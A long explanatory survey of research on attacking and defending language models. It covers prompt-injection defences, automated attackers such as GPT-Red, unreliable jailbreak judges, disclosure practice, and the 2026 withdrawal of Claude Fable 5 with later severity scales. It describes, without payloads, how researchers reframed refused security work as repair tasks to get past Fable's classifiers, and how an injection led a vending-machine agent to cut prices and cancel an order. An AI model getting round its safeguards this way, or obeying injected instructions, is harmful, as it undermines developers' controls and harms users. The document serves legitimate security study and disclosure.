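The attackers had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Against the detectors, for example, the search had access to the detector's confidence score after every attempt. In the test of MELON, knowing the defence's design helped, but most attacks succeeded without it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. A search given no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, and one given its exact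 details succeeded 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which fix the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text. Their design would have blocked attacks on most of the chosen tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that need a model or classifier to recognise an attack, but little evidence about those that limit what a successful attack can do.

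### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues found that people attack language models more reliably than an automated search does. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest participants and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. With images, by contrast, a simple program finds adversarial examples far more reliably than any person could.

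This comparison favours the people, since up to 500 of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person was therefore about as good as the search, and the people's clear advantage came from having many contestants with different ideas.

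The contest also shows why average success rates can mislead. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked against the undefended agent and 0.4% worked against the agent defended by MELON. If submissions were independent, an attacker with a 0.4% success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 173 attempts. The rates also depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted. On some models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with a defence than without one.

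Automated attackers have since improved a great deal. OpenAI's July 2026 post *GPT-Red* describes an attacking model that succeeded in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. The paper behind the post, *GPT-Red* by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), explains the training method, called self-play. The attacker may change one untrusted item, such as a web page or a file, and can test its changes on the defending model before submitting one. The attacker earns a reward if its attack works and follows the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As each improves, the other faces a harder opponent. With only one defender, the attacker tended to repeat a narrow kind of attack, so the researchers trained it against many.

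The 13% is compatible with the 100% in the earlier contest because OpenAI's researchers compared average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. GPT-5.5, a general model, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test attacks on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never tries. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating human attackers as the strongest test.

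### Who decides that an attack worked?

Jailbreak tests, unlike AgentDojo, need a judge to read each reply, and researchers built shared benchmarks partly to make this judging consistent. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, has 510 harmful behaviours and a classifier trained to grade replies. They first used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench, from the same year, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. It also collects researchers' jailbreaks so that others can repeat the tests.

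A judge that mainly looks for refusal phrases can badly overstate how often attacks succeed. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, used one to test seven small open models. It made Llama 3.1 8B look far more vulnerable than Llama 3 8B, with attack success rates of 40.8% and 16.8%. But its list of phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 recorded successes were such refusals, 49 of them from Llama 3.1 8B. When a language model acted as judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked that judge against human labels, so these figures are provisional.

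Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites Andriushchenko and colleagues' published results for two Claude models. Under a rule-based judge, their jailbreak worked on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a language-model judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 replies from HarmBench. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged replies that were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful replies that it flagged). Three chat models acting as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The number of replies a judge flags equals the number of harmful replies times recall divided by precision. For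 every 100 harmful replies in this set, the classifier would flag about 117 replies in total, the chat model with the lowest recall 6 or 7, and the one with the highest recall between 69 and 80.

Judges do worse on the output of real attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, several automated judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. People labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The result means that a second judge is a poor check on the first, not that judges are wrong about half of all replies.

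Errors like these favour attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If an attack produces 100 harmless replies to a request and counts as successful when the judge flags any of them, it has a 63% chance of a false success. One attack in the study, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this with

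corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision.

For example, a reported attack success rate of 80% becomes 40% if the judge's precision is 50%. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the strongest attack before the correction and the weakest after it. The correction leaves out any harmful replies that the judge missed, so it can make an attack look weaker than it is.

Having several judges vote doesn't solve the problem, because for some requests the judges in this study agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Collecting several flagged replies for each request works better than stopping at the first. An attack that trains on a judge's score needs even more care, because it may learn to raise the score without succeeding. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but provided no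 evidence about the defence. They checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Useless answers

Even when a model is correctly judged to have complied, its answer may not help anyone. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for instance, could count instructions as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, tried to measure the quality of answers. Its judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

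(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague but confident answer with ratings of 1 and 5 scores 0.5, and one with 5 on both scores 1. Under this measure, many jailbreaks looked much less effective than their inventors had reported. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks good at getting past refusals also tended to make the model less capable.

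A convincing answer can still be wrong, and researchers can't safely test whether instructions for a weapon work. *The Jailbreak Tax*, published by Kristina Nikolić and colleagues in 2025, avoids the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. The researchers then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They defined the tax as

(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

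"The Jailbreak Tax" measures the share of a model's accuracy that is lost after a jailbreak, so a model that falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%. Across the eight jailbreaks tested, the tax varied widely and reached 92% in the worst case. Cunningham and colleagues later saw similar losses on science questions with attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. Early success rates therefore probably exaggerated the danger of many jailbreaks, though not of those with a low tax.

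### Are the problems getting harder?

In February 2025, Rando and colleagues argued that problems in attacking and defending models had become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work might bring no meaningful progress.

Their argument about definitions covers unlearning as well as the lack of a clear test for harm. In unlearning, a developer tries to remove something from a trained model. This used to mean removing the influence of one training example, and a developer could compare the result with a model that had never seen it. Now it can mean removing everything a model knows about biological weapons while keeping the rest of its biology, and nobody can say exactly which knowledge belongs in which group.

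Solutions are harder to find for language models because the methods used for images needed a precisely defined problem. Researchers could prove that no change to an image within a stated limit would alter its label, or train against the worst change a strong search could find. According to Rando and colleagues, the defences for language models all lack such a foundation: training on known attacks or on attacks simulated inside the network, adding classifiers, and altering inputs at random. Searching for the worst case is also harder, since text can't be changed gradually and nobody can write a formula for harm.

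Attacks and defences are hard to evaluate because judges are unreliable, researchers struggle to measure whether a defence has made a general-purpose model less useful, and companies change commercial models without announcing it. An attack that worked in March may fail in April, and an outside researcher can't tell whether the company fixed the weakness or only blocked that prompt.

Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real weakness or to advance scientific understanding. An attack on a real product can be valuable even if nobody can define harm exactly. For scientific work, they recommend smaller problems with precise definitions, like the limit on pixel changes in image research.

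### The replies, and the evidence from 2026

Rando and colleagues also set out several opposing views. One is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real threats. The evidence on prompt injection supports this view. GPT-Red got an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order. This was a real system, and nobody needed a judge to see that the attack had worked. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, so their point about definitions applies much better to jailbreaks.

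Rando and colleagues dispute the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. The argument for that view is that an image classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the prompt. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent questions, and that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways. They also doubt defences that look for harm in a model's activations, because similar detectors for altered images failed in 2017. Later work has supported this doubt. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites attacks by Luke Bailey and colleagues that make a model produce harmful text while keeping its activations close to those for harmless text. These attacks beat leading detectors that read thousands of values at once.

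A third position accepts that models will sometimes fail and relies on the system around them. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but warn that outsiders cannot properly test defences that are complex and secret. Some of the 2026 evidence favours these systems. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary software, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test favoured the filter, though, because the developer knew exactly what the secrets were, whereas no one can list every dangerous reply about chemistry.

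*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that checks an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate was 4.2% before the attack was adapted to the defence and 2.6% afterwards. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the rate against defences inside the model had risen from near zero to over 90%. The 2026 result is preliminary, with a sample size of three. The paper also mentions a separate benchmark on which defences of this type, including CaMeL, blocked too many legitimate actions in realistic tasks. For jailbreaks, the best evidence still comes from Anthropic's bounty programme, in which the final version of its classifiers had one serious fault in 198,000 queries.

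Some researchers say that models are already getting safer. Rando and colleagues answer that newer models may resist the average attack better but have barely improved against the worst attacks. The strongest evidence against this view is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Like the adversarial training that withstood the 2018 tests, this method searches for new attacks instead of relying on a fixed list. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, with no loss of ordinary ability.

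The same model's other results still vary widely with the test. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack when Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from a 2025 contest. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% in tests on GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on types of task held out of its training. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of attempts succeeded when GPT-Red made new attacks on the model in scenarios like those of the contest. A real product would have further protection around the model. GPT-5.6 is much harder to attack than its predecessors, but an attacker who can keep trying still has a good chance of success.

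## How attacks were published and disclosed

People who find a way to attack a language model can post it online, write a paper about it, or tell only the developer. Their choices affected how quickly researchers learned of each attack and whether companies had time to prepare.

### Posts, preprints and reviewed papers

Hobbyists found many attacks before academics wrote about them. Users were sharing jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord by December 2022, seven months before Wei and colleagues explained why they worked. Prompt injection is a less clear case, because the paper by Branch and colleagues came out just before the Twitter example that made the problem famous.

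Anyone can discover attacks like these by trying prompts on a model. Attacks that need a model's weights, a lot of computing or access to the training data mostly came from researchers. Zou and colleagues' suffixes, the extraction of text from GPT-2 and the poisoning experiments all first appeared in papers. Following the whole subject therefore requires reading both papers and less formal sources, such as the tweets, company notices and forum posts that Gwern lists alongside conference papers in the *‘adversarial examples’ directory*.

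Preprints let researchers respond to each other without waiting for reviewers. The table shows how long reviewed publication took for some well-known papers.

| Paper | Preprint | Reviewed publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, on extraction from GPT-2 | Dec 2020 | USENIX Security, Aug 2021 | 8 months |
| Greshake and colleagues, on indirect prompt injection | Feb 2023 | AISec workshop, Nov 2023 | 9 months |
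| Carlini and colleagues, on poisoning web-scale datasets | Feb 2023 | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2024 | 15 months |
| Wei and colleagues, on why safety training fails | July 2023 | NeurIPS, Dec 2023 | 5 months |
| Zou and colleagues, on automated search | July 2023 | Usually cited as a preprint | – |
| Shen and colleagues, on jailbreaks shared online | Aug 2023 | CCS, Oct 2024 | 14 months |
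| Qi and colleagues, on the first few tokens | June 2024 | ICLR, Apr 2025 | 10 months |

Zou and colleagues' preprint was very influential without being accepted at a conference. Jain and colleagues posted defences against its suffixes in September 2023, and Robey and colleagues posted SmoothLLM in October. The attack soon became a standard test, and Chao, Mehrotra, Sheshadri and their colleagues all used it for comparison.

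Zou and colleagues skipped review, and later work cast doubt on how reliably their suffixes transferred and on how they had counted successes. Reviewers might have caught these problems, but they might also have missed them, just as ICLR's reviewers had accepted the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. The paper by Meade and colleagues is a better example of what review may add, because its claim about transfer became more cautious in the journal version.

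### Between fields and into companies

Researchers published this work across several fields rather than settling on one. Eric Wallace published universal triggers at EMNLP in 2019 and concealed poisoning at NAACL in 2021, both language-processing conferences. He also co-wrote the GPT-2 extraction paper at USENIX Security and a poisoning paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, before working on defences at OpenAI. Prompt injection papers have also appeared in more than one field. Liu and colleagues published their formal definition at a security conference in 2024, and Ye and colleagues published their study of role markers at ICML in 2026.

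Company researchers published attacks from early on. Christopher Meek, who wrote the 2005 paper on evading spam filters with Daniel Lowd, worked at Microsoft. Christian Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow were at Google when they wrote their papers on adversarial images. More recently, AI companies have published attacks on their own products, sometimes together with competitors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute on the study that found poisoning a model takes a near-constant number of samples.

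It is hard to say how much more often authors work at companies now, because neither NIST's count of papers nor Mia and colleagues' count of jailbreaks is broken down by the author's employer.

### Competitions and the people who enter them

Competitions let hobbyists attack models with permission and gave researchers the results. In 2023, Sander Schulhoff and colleagues ran HackAPrompt, a competition with increasingly difficult levels in which people tried to make language models print a set phrase despite prompts designed to prevent it. Their paper, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, published at EMNLP that year, describes more than 600,000 prompts submitted against three models.

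In Tensor Trust, an online game by Sam Toyer and colleagues, players wrote instructions to protect their own accounts and tried to break into other players' accounts by prompt injection. The preprint, which ICLR accepted for 2024, reported over 126,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. Players could see a defence fail and rewrite it, so the game tested attacks against opponents who adapted, which a fixed list of test prompts can't do. But the prize was an imaginary bank balance, so the results are weak evidence of how much harm the same attacks would do in a real product.

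Schulhoff later co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which included another public contest. Gray Swan, whose prompt injection tests compared current models, now runs the largest competitions. The company says it has more than 23,000 attackers in its community (Gray Swan, 2026), and it turns the techniques they find into benchmarks. Carnegie Mellon researchers founded Gray Swan, and its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, co-wrote the 2023 suffix paper with Zou. AI companies pay Gray Swan for private tests. It says it funds its public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest.

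For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Nanna Inie and colleagues interviewed dozens of people who attack language models. Most meant no harm and were testing limits out of curiosity, for fun or out of concern about the technology. They worked by hand, shared tricks and relied more on trial and error than on theory. Criminals are less likely to agree to an interview, so the study is a better description of the community that publishes jailbreaks than of everyone who uses them.

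In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, published at the SaTML conference in 2023, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that academics mostly study attacks that need detailed knowledge of a model and a lot of computation, while real attackers get past deployed systems with simple tricks. For example, phishing pages that were hard for a commercial detector to classify used methods such as blurring or cropping a company's logo.

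The evidence on language models partly supports the view that real attackers don't use gradients. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, and neither group would need to compute a gradient. But researchers also use gradient attacks to test the worst case, not only to imitate criminals. The gap between research attacks and real ones may also close as attacking models take over the skilled work, since an attacker can run someone else's program without understanding it.

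### The case for and against publishing

The main argument for publishing an attack is that developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and an attacker may find it anyway. Publication also lets other researchers check whether a fix works and lets customers judge a product's risks. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to software flaws found with AI, noting that the security community and the US government have long considered responsible disclosure worthwhile on balance.

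However, anyone can use a published attack until the developer responds. With ordinary software, the danger shrinks once people install a patch. A jailbreak may still work after a patch if someone rewords it, and developers cannot recall open models that people have already downloaded. Google cites the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

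Javier Rando's 2024 blog post *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* argued that researchers were producing one jailbreak after another without learning much about security, as they had done with adversarial images. On this view, a new attack on a model already known to be breakable adds some risk and hardly any knowledge. The argument is weaker for a paper that breaks a published defence, because people might otherwise rely on that defence.

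Researchers usually warn the developer before publishing, as Preamble did with prompt injection. Zou and colleagues told the affected companies about their adversarial suffixes before posting the paper, and Anthropic briefed other developers about many-shot jailbreaking. Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 that ChatGPT could be made to repeat its training data, then waited 90 days to publish, a common disclosure period in software security.

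### Where to send a report

Since 1988, software researchers have been able to report flaws to a neutral body, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon. It brings the affected companies together to fix each flaw and publishes the details after a limited delay, so no company can keep a reported flaw secret indefinitely.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company graded their reports by rules they couldn't see. Anthropic's agreement covered even faults it had already fixed. It was unclear whether researchers could tell another company that the same jailbreak worked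 on its model.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI left jailbreaks out of their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automatic reply. Some jailbreakers prefer to post their findings on X.

Publishing such a jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help someone build a weapon, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let companies keep the prompts and harmful outputs secret. They would still allow researchers to tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and to describe the finding in general terms after a fix. They also want an independent organisation to receive and grade reports. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports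 about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, though it works only if developers choose to cooperate.

Both authors have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But the terms of the bounty programmes are public, and the criticism of them doesn't depend on either author's experience.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

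On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had safety classifiers that blocked most requests useful for breaking into computer systems.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable to do security work that it was supposed to refuse. They described it in an unpublished paper, and Amazon told Anthropic, as was the usual practice. But according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. *How a warning from Amazon led the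 White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a slightly different account from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model. They gave it 90 minutes, a person close to the company told Fortune. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

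The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute, though David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, denied any connection.

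Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington to explain its defences. Willison (2026) noted reports that they included Nicholas Carlini, who had spent years breaking other people's defences. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, numbering over 100 according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public could use the model again on 1 July.

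### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials considered the bypass serious because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the fault or take the model down.

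In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. It warned that withdrawing models over such findings would stop every leading developer from releasing new ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

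This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's paper gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have found more dangerous flaws in software the researchers did not try. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to play down the finding.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Microsoft's first bug bounty, supported Anthropic after the company showed her the paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code's security. The researchers then framed the job as ordinary repair work and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and argued that no one could block it without making the model worse for defenders.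 A script that tests a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, which could explain why Anthropic described one result as a demonstration of an exploit.

Moussouris appears to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Dozens of other security specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, but they relied on public accounts. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but he thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked, because a government needs to be able to demand this in an emergency.

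Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, the kind of drawback Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer this channel to the bounty programmes because anyone can use it without a non-disclosure agreement and can publish later at an agreed time. But it pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

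### Scales of severity

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak. Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws, and 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* had already proposed a similar system for jailbreaks, but the leading developers had not adopted a common one. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had discussed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rating takes four steps:

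1. Score the capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If this is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. Score its breadth, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it.
3. Add the four scores and convert the total into a level.
4. Raise the level if the total understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software. Nobody may lower it.

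Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers take control of many servers. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers gain much less. At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that removes a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

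Amazon's finding would probably have rated CJS-0 by this method, since Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models could do the same work. The scale therefore favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Officials were worried that someone had got past the safeguards on a very capable model, and none of the four scores measures that directly.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its own version. According to Kumari in *Explained*, it aims to provide a common method for rating attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. It uses almost the same questions as Anthropic's draft but scores each from 0 to 3. The table follows Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

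| Anthropic's draft | Forum's version | Forum's score of 0 | Forum's score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | Similar to the model with no safeguards |
| Breadth | Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
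| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, and the other two scores make up its likelihood. Adding all four could rank a less dangerous jailbreak above a more dangerous one. A jailbreak that scored 1 for capability gain and 3 for everything else would total 10, while one that scored 3 for capability gain and 0 for everything else would total only 3, even though it might give a skilled attacker a far more dangerous ability. To limit this problem, the Forum treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rest.

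Both scales compare a jailbreak with whatever else attackers can use at the time, including other companies' models. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but one company's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak on another company's model, and ratings will go out of date as models improve. The Forum cautions that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.
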